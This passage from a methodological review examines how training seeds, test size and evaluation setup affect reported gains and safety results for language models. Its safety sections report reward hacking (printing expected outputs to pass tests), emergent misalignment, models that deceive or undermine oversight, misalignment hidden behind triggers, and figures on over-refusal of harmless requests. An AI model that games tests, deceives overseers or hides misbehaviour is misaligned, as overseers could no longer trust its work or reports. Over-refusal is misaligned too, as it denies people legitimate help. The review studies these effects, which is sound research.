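Generating more answers to each question removes most of the sampling noise but does not reduce the noise from having only 30 questions. A longer test reduces both, which leaves variation between training runs as the largest source of noise. Comparing two models on the same questions cancels part of the question noise, because a hard question lowers both scores.

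In *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) report standard errors that measure only the variation from sampling answers. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on many different sets of recorded agent work and had each resulting model attempt every test task three times. The model trained on the best software-repair dataset scored 32.3% on 100 tasks, with a standard error of 1.8 points. Drawing a different 100 tasks could add as much as 4.7 points of uncertainty, and retraining would add more.

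Very small tests can also mislead researchers choosing between versions of a model. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of work on one or a few graphics processors, describes a search agent that scored 66.7% on one set of questions and 41.7% on another. Each set had about 36 questions, which gives a margin of about ±16 points. With 500 questions per set, the scores fell to 55.6% and 35.0%. Such a fall is expected, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be a lucky one.

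### Published gains that shrank

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested recently released reasoning models under one standard procedure. Scores on mathematics tests depended on the sampling seed, temperature, prompt format, and even the hardware and software used for testing. Under equal conditions, most reinforcement-learning methods improved scores only modestly, and by far less than their developers had claimed. Gains from supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions held up better. The study varied the seeds used to sample answers but not those used in training, so it did not measure how much results would change if the models were retrained.

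A gain can also look too large because the starting score is too low. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) compared the starting scores in several well-known papers with scores for the same models from standardised tests or the models' developers. They report that the papers had often understated the starting model's ability. In some cases, the score after reinforcement learning was no better than a properly measured score before it. A model may do badly at first because of an unsuitable prompt or answer format, and training can then raise its score by teaching the format. Repeating the training with new seeds would not reveal this error, because every run would be compared with the same understated score.

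Verma ran into similar problems. One test cut off the model's reasoning after 512 tokens, often before it reached an answer, so a sound model looked broken. With a limit of 2,048 tokens and other corrections, the trained model scored 90.5% and its starting model 89.5%. On 200 questions, the standard error of that difference is about 3 points, so a 1-point difference is not evidence of a gain. In another case, a 14-billion-parameter model scored 16.7 points higher than its starting model when both always chose the most likely next token. With the models' longer reasoning mode switched on, it scored 23.6 points lower than the starting model, averaged over four seeds.

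### Gains from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on random rewards raised its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. Rewarding wrong answers also raised the score, but random and wrong-answer rewards often failed to improve models from the Llama and OLMo families.

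With random rewards, each answer is as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one, so the model should learn nothing on average. Shao and colleagues propose that clipping breaks this balance. With the usual clipping range, the loss can push a token's probability from 0.9 all the way up to 1, but it stops pushing it down at 0.72. Random rewards therefore tend to reinforce what the model was already likely to write. When the team removed clipping, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain.

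Training strengthened Qwen2.5-Math's habit of reasoning in computer code, which the model wrote without running. The share of answers with such code rose from 65% to over 90%, and these answers were more often correct. Models without a similarly useful habit could not improve in this way. On this account, the training brought out a skill the model already had.

Later work questioned how much of the gain was real. Chandak and colleagues considered the starting scores in *Spurious Rewards* and other papers too low. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen2.5 could often complete MATH-500 problems from their opening words, which suggests that the problems were in its pretraining data. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady improvement. The random-reward result is therefore weak evidence about reinforcement learning in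 general, but it is a good reason to include a random-reward run as a control.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, used random rewards as a control when they trained a newer Qwen model to reason in Greek. Before reinforcement learning, the model left out the required final answer line on 24% of questions. Correct rewards cut this to 2.5%, while random rewards made no difference, so not just any reward would have fixed the format.

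### One model trained three times

Before using reinforcement learning, Kirouane and Petrocheilos spent weeks comparing supervised fine-tuning datasets by their effect on a 1,000-question Greek test. They then trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed. The seed set the order of the training examples and the random starting values of the weights that LoRA adds to the model. All three models answered the same questions and always chose the most likely next token, so neither the questions nor random sampling could make their scores differ.

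| Seed | Score | Logic questions | Answers without the required final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The three runs' scores span 7.7 points, with a standard deviation of 4.4. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate that the choice of questions on a test this size produces a sampling error of ±3.4 points, and they conclude that training noise is about twice as large. If ±3.4 is the usual 95% margin, the corresponding standard deviation is about 1.7, and the ratio is closer to 2.5. Three runs are too few to estimate this ratio well. The 95% interval for the standard deviation between seeds is 2.3 to 27.7 points, so training noise could be only slightly larger than the noise from question choice, or many times larger.

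One bad run accounts for almost all of the spread, and most of its loss is in logic, where the model must judge whether a statement is true, false or unknown. In one of the team's models, a change of seed cut the success rate on true statements from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model answered "unknown" instead. The logic score averages the success rates for the three classes, so this 67-point fall lowers it by about 22 points. Logic is one of three subjects in the total, which therefore falls by about 7 points. A narrow change in behaviour can thus cause a large drop in a benchmark score. The team interprets this change as a shift in which answer the model favours when unsure.

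Every effect the team had measured from changing the data or training recipe was smaller than the range between seeds, and they withdrew five conclusions. Under the power formula, a stricter 90% chance of detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would require about 11 seeds per version, and an effect of 3.2 points would require about 40. They did not have the resources to run either number.

The same noise also weakens one of the team's negative findings. They compared 15,607 training examples chosen for the quality of their reasoning with the same number chosen at random. The scores were 69.5 and 69.0, and they concluded that the selection had no effect. But if single runs have a standard deviation of 4.4 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 6.2, so the comparison could miss a gain or loss of several points.

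One effect on accuracy was unlikely to be due to chance. A second phase of training, which added examples with direct answers, lowered accuracy by 6.9 points. This drop is smaller than the 7.7-point range, but the estimate comes from 15 separately trained models instead of two. When the team randomly shuffled the models' labels, a difference this large appeared with a probability of 0.0008.

Some other measurements barely changed with the seed. All three models reasoned almost entirely in Greek, which the starting model never did on a Greek question, and the typical length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. But the rate of missing answer lines ranged from 3% to 41%, so behaviour is not always more stable than accuracy.

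### Seed variance in other experiments from 2026

Several reinforcement-learning experiments found much less variation. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, trained models to solve programming problems and repeated three of their settings with three seeds. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *QLPO*, tested a version of GRPO that favours short correct answers and long wrong ones when choosing which answers to train on. They repeated both this version and ordinary GRPO with three seeds on two models.

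| Experiment | Average score | Spread | What the spread covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek reasoning, 35B model, supervised (Kirouane and Petrocheilos) | 73.8 | 4.4 | Three training seeds |
| Code, 32B model, small tests only (Zheng and colleagues) | 61.7 | 0.5 | Three training seeds |
| Code, 32B model, all tests (Zheng and colleagues) | 61.6 | 0.2 | Three training seeds |
| Code, 7B model (Zheng and colleagues) | – | about 0.7 to 1.0 | Three training seeds |
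| Mathematics and science, 7B model, GRPO (Chen and colleagues) | 68.7 | 0.5 | Three training seeds |
| Same model, QLPO (Chen and colleagues) | 69.0 | 0.4 | Three training seeds |
| Mathematics and science, 3B model, GRPO (Chen and colleagues) | 43.0 | 0.7 | Three training seeds |
| Same model, QLPO (Chen and colleagues) | 43.4 | 0.6 | Three training seeds |
| Software repair by agents, 8B model, supervised (Raoof and colleagues) | 32.3 | 1.8 (standard error) | Repeated attempts by one model |

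The Greek result is about ten times as variable as most of the others, even though it comes from supervised training, which lacks the feedback loop that can magnify small differences in reinforcement learning. One possible reason is that LoRA adds weights with random starting values. The code runs all began from the same fine-tuned model, so their seeds did not vary the starting weights, which were a major source of spread in the Breakout experiment. The code and QLPO scores also average over several answers per question, which makes them less sensitive to small changes. Three runs are also too few to reliably reveal occasional failures. If each run has a one-in-three chance of going badly, all three will look fine about 30% of the time.

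Model size may also affect how much results vary between seeds. In the code experiments, the 7-billion-parameter model varied more than the 32-billion-parameter one. Among Huang and colleagues' summarisation models, the smallest also varied most. Large models are harder to retrain, however. One 32-billion-parameter run took Zheng and colleagues about 44 hours on 256 graphics processors, or more than 11,000 processor-hours.

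The runs with different seeds don't establish whether QLPO improves accuracy. On the 7B model, the difference of 0.3 points gives a t of only about 0.8. The 95% interval runs from about 0.7 points worse to 1.3 points better, which rules out a large loss of accuracy. The evidence that QLPO shortens answers is stronger. Average length fell from 9,256 tokens to 6,753 on the 7B model and from 2,095 to 1,071 on the 3B model, with t values of about 3.2 and 5.8, both significant at the 5% level.

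The main results table in *QLPO* gives scores on five tests without mentioning repeated runs. For two of the five models, the appendix reports three-seed means, which exactly match the averages of the five scores in the main table. Chen and colleagues therefore probably used three-seed averages in the main table too, at least for these two models, although they do not say so. They report no seed spread for the other three models, so their remark that small losses of accuracy lie within ordinary training noise is an assumption for those three.

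### How much a lead of three points shows

In *PRIOR*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model that can enlarge parts of an image or run Python code while answering a question. The first version learned from 2,000 recorded solutions, three-quarters of which used a tool at least four times. For the second, they kept only the solutions with the most reasoning before each tool call, about a quarter of the original training text, and repeated them to match the first version's total amount of training. After both versions went through the same reinforcement learning with GRPO, the second scored 69.75% on 6,431 questions and the first scored 66.24%.

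The choice of questions is unlikely to explain this 3.5-point lead, since it gives the difference a standard error of only about 0.8 points. Retraining adds more variation. If the standard deviation between seeds is 1 point, as in the 7B code experiments, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. Together, the two sources give a standard error of 1.6 points, and the lead is 2.2 times that. If the standard deviation between seeds were 4.4 points, as in the Greek study, a 3.5-point lead would be ordinary.

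The filtered subset has a smaller lead in the comparison that best isolates reasoning length. Hu and colleagues also drew a random subset that matched the filtered one in data source, type of tool, number of calls and length. It scored 68.39%, which is 1.4 points lower and less than one standard error under the more favourable assumption about seeds. In an experiment that shortened the reasoning in the same examples, the score fell from 67.92% to 65.85%. This supports the team's explanation, but the gap is also small enough for retraining noise to matter.

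Three runs of each version might still not settle the question. In an invented example, the filtered version averages 69.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the unfiltered one averages 67.5 with a standard deviation of 1.1. Welch's t-test gives

$$t = \frac{69.6 - 67.5}{\sqrt{0.2^2/3 + 1.1^2/3}} \approx 3.3$$

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the unfiltered version's three runs, so the test has only about two degrees of freedom, a measure of how much information the runs provide about the spread. At that number, t must exceed about 4.1 to be significant at the 5% level, and the result falls short, with p at about 0.08.

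The result would miss the threshold even if every filtered run beat every unfiltered one. Six runs can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, and two of those splits completely separate the high scores from the low ones, so a test based only on the order of the runs cannot give a p-value below 0.10. With four runs of each version there are 70 splits, and complete separation gives a p-value of about 0.03. A lead in all three pairs of runs is encouraging evidence, but a fourth run of each version could make the result significant.

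### What a single run can support

Some gains are far larger than plausible noise. In Chen and colleagues' tests, GRPO raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on MATH-500 from 67.8% to 87.6%, while the spread across seeds was below 1 point for the smaller models they measured. Raoof and colleagues compared 95 sources of training tasks, and the resulting scores on software repair ranged from 0% to 32%. A new seed would be unlikely to reverse the order of the best and worst sources.

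Variation between runs could easily change the order of methods with similar scores. When Raoof and colleagues filtered their tasks, they got the best average score, 17.4%, by keeping those on which GPT-5 wrote the longest responses. Keeping those with the shortest responses came second, with 16.0%, and random choice came last, with 14.1%. Since opposite rules both appeared to help, part of their advantage may come from an unlucky run with the random tasks. Raoof and colleagues are more cautious about the effect of rewriting the task descriptions, describing those differences as within noise.

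Models can also differ much more in their behavior than in their total scores. In the 32B code experiments, one reward checked programs only on small inputs and another used all the tests. The overall scores were 61.7% and 61.6%. On hard problems, programs exceeded their time or memory limits 17.3% of the time with the first reward and 8.7% with the second, with standard deviations of 1.3 and 0.9 points (t of about 9). Wrong answers and crashes were more common with the second reward, at 49.0% compared with 37.5%. One run per reward would probably have been enough to show this trade-off, but repeated runs were needed to establish that.

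Verma argues that whether a single seed is enough depends on what the researcher is measuring. His example of an acceptable single-seed result comes from speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and a larger one checks them. The researcher measures how many guesses the larger model accepts on average. This varied little between prompts and by only 1.6 percentage points across sampling temperatures, from which he estimates an uncertainty of about ±2 points. He also accepts a single seed for measurements of speed that cover repeated batches, but not for a two-point gain in accuracy from reinforcement learning or a claim that a method trains stably.

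Testing one trained system on many prompts or batches can measure its performance precisely, but it cannot show how much a newly trained system would differ. If someone retrained the small guessing model, its acceptance rate might change by more than 2 points. Verma's bound therefore applies only to the model he tested, not to the method that produced it.

He applied the same standard to his own earlier claims. He retracted his claim that storing a model's weights in a 4-bit format caused no loss of quality compared with BF16, because it rested on one seed and did not hold up over more. The evidence grew stronger for his claim that full fine-tuning had made a model worse in its longer reasoning mode, with a t-statistic above 5 against every comparable model. He also warns against blaming the seed too quickly when a result fails to replicate, because one of his own replication failures came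 from a changed software library.

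## Safety behaviour measured over repeated training runs

Safety scores, like mathematics scores, vary with the sampled answers, the choice of test prompts and the training run. To find out whether a training method makes models safer or more dangerous, researchers have to train several models with it and test each one. Most experiments that do this use supervised fine-tuning, and there is less evidence from reinforcement learning.

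### Asking one model again and training a new one

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) studied how much the answers of finished models vary. He gave 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests had answers with different labels.

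The share of inconsistent requests depends on the number of attempts. A model that complies with a request 2% of the time has a 33% chance of complying at least once in 20 attempts, which makes the request count as inconsistent. The share also depends on how responses are labelled. Averaged over the four models, 24.9% of requests had mixed labels, but only 11.4% did when Larsen counted partial help as refusal.

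The overall refusal rate varies much less than the individual answers. Even if 28% of the 876 requests each had an independent 50% chance of being refused, the refusal rate would have a standard deviation of only 0.9 percentage points. But individual answers matter to a user who can ask again. Larsen estimates that, among requests a model fully answered at least once, the typical one would take about two attempts to get a full answer.

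Even at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next token and should repeat its answers exactly, 5% to 12% of requests changed label across five repeats. Rounding in the inference engine probably explains part of this, since the text itself varied. Llama 3.1 8B produced the same text all five times for 73% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 18%. The judge was also inconsistent, since nine of the 81 requests for which Qwen's label changed had five identical answers.

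None of these seeds affected training. They determined which words the finished models drew from their probabilities, whereas a training seed helps determine those probabilities. Larsen's results therefore apply to these four models and don't show how retrained versions would behave.

### Harmless data and five seeds

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) varied both kinds of seed in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They used supervised fine-tuning with LoRA on two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. The training data came from Dolly and Alpaca, two general instruction-and-answer datasets, and included no safety-related questions. For each combination of model and dataset, they trained five times with different seeds and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. They scored harmfulness as the share of 440 unsafe requests that a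 model fulfilled.

Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in all four combinations, and further passes never brought the average back down. The size of the increase depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, Llama models trained on Dolly for four passes scored from 0.73 to 0.82.

The 9-point range appears to come from tests at temperature 0.7, so it includes some sampling noise. With 440 requests and a score near 0.78, that noise has a standard deviation of at most about 2 points. Noise alone would typically spread five scores over no more than 4.6 points, about half the observed range. The training seed therefore probably mattered, but 9 points overstates its usual effect because this was the widest range among 20 sets of models.

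The team also found that the fine-tuned Llama models were, on average, more harmful at temperature 0.7 than at 0. But the ranges overlapped so much that, for some seeds, a single run would have shown no difference or the opposite.

To find out why harmless data has this effect, Fraser and colleagues had Llama answer the same questions itself, then trained it on those answers. Harmfulness rose much less, and after one pass on the Dolly questions it fell. Each dataset again had five runs, so this difference does not depend on one lucky seed. The difference suggests that the main cause was the unfamiliar content of the data rather than the mechanics of fine-tuning.

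The cause of the increase is less certain. The paper describes both starting models as instruction-tuned but links to versions that had only been pretrained. If the experiments used those versions, some of the increase may come from the models learning to follow instructions in general, including harmful ones, rather than from losing earlier safety training.

GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, became safer on average when the team fine-tuned it on Alpaca through OpenAI's interface, also with five seeds, though the spread was large. OpenAI's logs show a check against its usage policies before each new model became available, and Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added other safeguards. OpenAI does not disclose its fine-tuning method, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the data and the safeguards.

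### A safety method and its margin over four seeds

Safety training can be just as variable when it teaches a model to refuse. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained an on-off switch for each of a language model's MLP neurons (units in the layers between the attention layers) to find a small group with which the model still refuses harmful requests when the other neurons are off. Less than 1% of the neurons were enough. Switching off this "refusal circuit" in Llama-3-8B raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 48% to 91%.

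The paper's training method, Safety Circuit Alignment, changes only the circuit's weights. To test whether the choice of neurons matters, the team compared this method with training an equal number of randomly chosen neurons. They trained four models with each version, using a different seed for each, and tested them on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. The training was probably supervised, judging by the scores, which are close to the paper's other supervised results and far from its DPO results. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded, with standard deviations across the four seeds.

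| Model | Circuit | Random neurons | Difference | Interval in the paper | Interval over seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.5% ± 3.3 | 20.3% ± 6.0 | 14.8 | 11.5 to 18.6 | 5.8 to 23.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 11.3% ± 5.5 | 19.8% ± 3.4 | 8.5 | 4.7 to 12.4 | 0.2 to 16.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.4% ± 2.4 | 12.6% ± 7.0 | 7.2 | 3.8 to 10.9 | −3.4 to 17.8 |

The circuit version was safer on average for all three models. But Yu and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling the 159 requests, which treats the trained models as fixed. The last column gives intervals from Welch's t-test on the four seeds instead, and these are more than twice as wide. For Mistral, the interval includes zero, so four runs are not enough to establish that the circuit version is safer.

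If the scores follow bell curves with these spreads, a researcher who trained each version once would rank them in the wrong order about 2% of the time for Llama, 10% for Qwen and 16% for Mistral. The evidence for Llama is stronger than the table suggests. The team trained 18 models with different random sets of neurons, and 11.3% of requests succeeded on the best of them, compared with 8.8% on the worst circuit model.

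The paper's main results table gives a single score for each method, where lower is better. The circuit method scored 6.9% on Qwen, well below its four-seed average of 11.3%, and 2.5% on Mistral, where its average was 5.4%. Ordinary LoRA training, which can change weights throughout the model, scored 0.6% on both models. On Llama, it did worse than the circuit method, at 17.0% compared with 5.7%. Which method scored better therefore varies by model, and this comparison has no repeated seeds. Ordinary training also made the models refuse more harmless requests (28.4% compared with 6.8% on Qwen), so the better method depends partly on how much a developer minds unnecessary refusals.

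Repeated runs also found different refusal circuits in the same model. Pairs of independently extracted circuits shared on average only 26% of their combined neurons. Each circuit could produce refusals by itself, so a researcher who extracted only one could easily have mistaken it for the only mechanism.

### Political values after DPO and GRPO

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO on the same opinions, so their work includes reinforcement learning. They took survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans chose different answers, and reworded each one 25 times for training. In each training set, a fixed proportion of the examples had the Democratic answer and the rest had the Republican one. After training, the researchers asked the original questions and calculated

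$$\mathrm{Agreement} = \frac{n_D}{n_D + n_R}$$

where n_D and n_R are the numbers of answers that match the Democratic and Republican majorities. If 60% of the examples are Democratic and the model's agreement is also 0.60, the model reflects its data. With this mixture, supervised fine-tuning gave Llama-3.1-8B an agreement of 0.72, so training had amplified the imbalance.

The team used five training paths, all beginning with supervised fine-tuning. They ran every path with three seeds on three models and 11 mixtures, from entirely Republican to entirely Democratic. The seed controlled the order of the data, the initial LoRA weights and, for GRPO, the sampled answers. The table gives the standard deviation of the agreement score between seeds, as a root mean square over the 11 mixtures.

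| Training path | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.042 | 0.033 | 0.023 |
| Supervised, then DPO | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Supervised, then GRPO | 0.025 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| Supervised, then DPO, then GRPO | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.037 |
| Supervised, then GRPO, then DPO | 0.056 | 0.018 | 0.076 |

The general pattern of amplification appeared with all three seeds. GRPO's results varied across seeds about three times as much as DPO's on Qwen and five times as much on OLMo, but the two varied almost equally on Llama. Liu, Xu and colleagues suggest that GRPO varies more because, unlike DPO, it samples new answers during training. However, the largest spread in the table comes from a path that ends with DPO.

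Differences between paths are harder to establish than amplification. With 60% Democratic examples, Llama's agreement was 0.75 after DPO and 0.70 after GRPO. Given the spreads in the table, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.034, so a gap of 0.05 could easily be chance. The team's conclusion that GRPO usually amplifies less than DPO is more reliable than any one comparison because it is based on averages over many mixtures, models and topics. However, the team ran multiple seeds only for the political questions, not for those on education and religion.

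The test format had a larger effect than the seed. When the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, more Democratic training data usually made the models' answers agree less with Democrats' answers. Training had apparently made the models more likely to choose certain option numbers as well as certain opinions.

### Emergent misalignment and the length of answers

Training on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, credit its discovery to Betley and colleagues, who in 2025 fine-tuned language models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Later experiments produced the same effect with bad medical advice and risky financial advice. Other researchers reported that a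 small amount of good data could quickly reverse it.

Rao and colleagues tested how easily a model moves between the two states. They used supervised LoRA to train Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. At regular points they asked it eight harmless questions, 50 times each. An answer counted as misaligned if a language-model judge scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment with human values and above 50 for coherence.

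The first round of risky advice produced emergent misalignment. As few as 40 safe examples then removed most of it, and the model stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the team matched the lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again. They conclude that the apparent rapid realignment was largely an effect of response length.

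The experiment casts more doubt on the claim that a little good data produces a lasting repair than on the claim that narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour. The first round of bad data caused misalignment with both a minimal LoRA and a much larger one. Rao and colleagues used one model and report no repeated seeds, so their results give no estimate of how much the misalignment rate varies between runs. They also looked for a sudden change in the LoRA weights, which an earlier team had linked to the start of misalignment. They found one at about step 200, but the model's behaviour did not change at that point.

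Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found the effect harder to avoid. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. If some schedule could teach the narrow task without the broad misbehaviour, one run should have had both a lower training loss and clearly better alignment than another. The largest alignment gap of this kind shrank as they sampled more test answers. A real difference between the trained models would have remained, so most of the gap was probably sampling noise.

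This is evidence of stability across learning schedules, but only indirect evidence of stability across seeds. The team also found that misalignment usually increased as the training loss fell. Two runs that stop at different losses can therefore differ in misalignment simply because one has learned more of the bad data.

The measured rate also depends on how researchers define misalignment. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out that most studies copy the original test, whose results are sensitive to its few questions, its judge and its thresholds. They measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately across eight open models and 13 training datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. Runs with different seeds could therefore have similar overall rates but differ in the kinds of misbehaviour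 they produce.

A general test can also miss misalignment that a more specific test finds. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning on advice that is good in its own context, such as choosing farm animals by sex. The models then applied the same idea to people. Across four models, misaligned answers to questions about gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29–51%. On the standard questions for emergent misalignment, the rate never exceeded 2%.

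The team did the same for privacy and physical safety, and misalignment on the matching test rose in all 12 combinations of model and topic. Because the 12 models were trained separately, this is good evidence for the direction of the effect. The smallest increases are less certain. Misalignment on physical safety rose by only 5.6 and 6.3 points in the two Llama models, less than the 9-point range between Fraser and colleagues' most variable runs. Training on a different topic could also lower misalignment. After training on the privacy data, Llama-3-8B's misalignment on physical safety fell from 20.9% to 10.4%.

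### Reward hacking, seed by seed

A model rewarded for passing tests may learn to pass them without solving the problem, for example by printing the expected answers. This is called reward hacking. *hacktrace* (2026) reports the outcomes of 20 training runs on programming problems, ten for each of two values of a setting called λ. The training presumably used reinforcement learning with the visible tests as the reward, and λ was presumably the weight of a penalty for suspected hacking.

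| Outcome | λ = 0 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 7 runs | 2 runs |
| Honest | 1 run | 7 runs |
| Collapsed | 2 runs | 1 run |

The hacking runs at λ = 0 passed the visible tests on at least 90% of problems but all the tests on only 1.7%. The honest runs at λ = 10 passed the visible tests on 42% to 55% of problems and all the tests on 23% to 45%. The collapsed runs passed nothing. Honest runs were not always useful, since the one at λ = 0 passed the visible tests on 8% of problems and all the tests on none.

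Raising λ from 0 to 10 probably helps. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives p = 0.02 for the increase in honest runs and p = 0.07 for the decrease in hacking runs. However, the kind of model produced still depended on the seed. At λ = 10, the gap between the two pass rates ranged from 0 to 85 percentage points, and the average of 22 represents neither the honest runs nor the worst hacking run. Huang and colleagues' smallest summarisation models split similarly.

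In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found that the step at which hacking starts during reinforcement learning on programming tasks also varies substantially between repeated runs, and that the model's initial hacking rate does not determine it. They therefore predict a distribution of starting steps for each training recipe instead of a single step. Their simulator learns from a few smaller runs, and its predictions of the median starting step were off by 11.3%. The variation in starting step means that two runs may differ in a safety test only because one stopped before hacking began.

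*Countdown-Code* (2026) separates the effects of supervised and reinforcement training. Three Qwen models were trained first on recorded solutions and then with reinforcement learning on number puzzles that allowed cheating. Hacking increased in all three on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. Qwen3-8B's hacking rate was 3% after supervised training and 17% after reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's rate rose from 4% before any of this training to 41% at the end.

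The increase in all three models supports the conclusion that this training encourages hacking. The paper also concludes that models specialised in code are more susceptible, but it bases this on a comparison of different models, not on repeated runs. If outcomes vary between seeds as much as they do in *hacktrace*, the difference between 17% and 41% could come from the seed. All three papers concern reward hacking in code, so they do not show how much deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) varies between reinforcement-learning runs.

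### Direction, size and sign

The table sorts the main effects by whether their direction held when the researchers repeated the training or changed its conditions.

| Effect | Training | What differed between runs | Direction | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless data makes small open models more harmful | Supervised | Five seeds | Held for both models and both datasets | Up to 9 points between runs |
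| Training the refusal circuit beats training random neurons | Probably supervised | Four seeds | Held on average for three models, uncertain for Mistral | Lead of 7 to 15 points |
| Training amplifies the majority opinion | Supervised, DPO and GRPO | Three seeds | Held | Standard deviation of 0.012 to 0.076 |
| Risky advice causes emergent misalignment | Supervised | Learning schedules | Held | Grows as training loss falls |
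| A little safe data protects against later risky advice | Supervised | Length of the safe answers | Disappeared when lengths matched | – |
| Training on visible tests leads to hacking | Probably reinforcement | Ten seeds | Differed between runs | From none to nearly complete |

In the supervised experiments, a new seed changed the size of an effect but did not reverse its average direction. The reversals came from using GPT-4o-mini instead of an open model, reversing the order of the answer options, or training on data about a different topic.

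The *hacktrace* runs produced an honest model with some seeds and a hacking one with others. A mean and standard deviation describe harmfulness scores of 0.73 to 0.82 reasonably well, but they are misleading when outcomes split this way. It is more useful to report the share of runs that produce a hacking model, though ten runs estimate it only roughly. Two hacking runs out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

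## What developers can conclude about safety from one training run

A developer who trains one model and finds nothing dangerous in its tests could conclude that this model behaves safely in those tests, that the training method makes models safer, or that the next model trained the same way will also be safe. Seed variance hardly affects the conclusion about this model, because its weights no longer change. Whether the method makes models safer depends on the average over possible runs, so one lucky run can make the method look safer than it is. Predicting the next model's safety is harder still, because a method that works well on average can occasionally produce an unsafe model.

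### Testing the finished model

Users interact with one set of weights, not the average of ten training runs, and the developer can test exactly those weights before release. If another seed would have produced a worse model, that model can't harm anyone because it doesn't exist.

Testing is also cheap compared with training. If a model gives n independent answers and none is harmful, the highest rate of harmful answers still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is

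$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 3,000 harmless answers this is 0.1%, provided that users' prompts resemble the test prompts.

Tests also let a developer discard bad runs. Suppose one run in ten produces a dangerous model, and the tests catch 90% of dangerous models and never reject a safe one. Out of 1,000 runs, 900 safe models and 10 dangerous ones would pass. Testing would therefore reduce the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 1.1% (10/910) among those that pass, even if the developer never measured seed variance.

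The chance that a model that passes is dangerous still depends on how often the training recipe produces dangerous models. If 70% of runs were dangerous, the share that hacked in *hacktrace* without the penalty, 300 safe models and 70 dangerous ones would pass the same tests. About 19% of the models that passed would then be dangerous.

Tests can also miss a problem altogether if they check the wrong behavior or context, and training more models would not fix that. Domingues and colleagues cite work by Dubiński and colleagues (2026) in which some treatments for emergent misalignment hid it instead of removing it. The treated models passed standard tests but misbehaved when the context contained certain triggers. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied models at OpenAI that had learned reward hacking on real coding tasks. The models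 showed no broad misalignment, but they were deceptive and undermined oversight more often.

A test score can even change while the model stays the same. OpenAI (2026) corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a health benchmark, because the earlier evaluation was misconfigured, according to the changelog in the model's system card. A later entry adds information about "dots", always-on agents powered by the same model. An agent that runs continuously can meet situations that never arise in a short conversation, so a developer may need new tests even if the model hasn't been retrained.

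Some developers and researchers organise such evidence into a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. By that definition, a safety case can rest on tests of one finished model, but it needs evidence from repeated runs if part of the argument is that the training method reliably produces safe models.

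### From one model to the method

To show that a method improves safety, researchers compare models trained with it and without it. If they train only one model of each kind, testing those two models on more prompts does not show how much of the difference came from the random seed.

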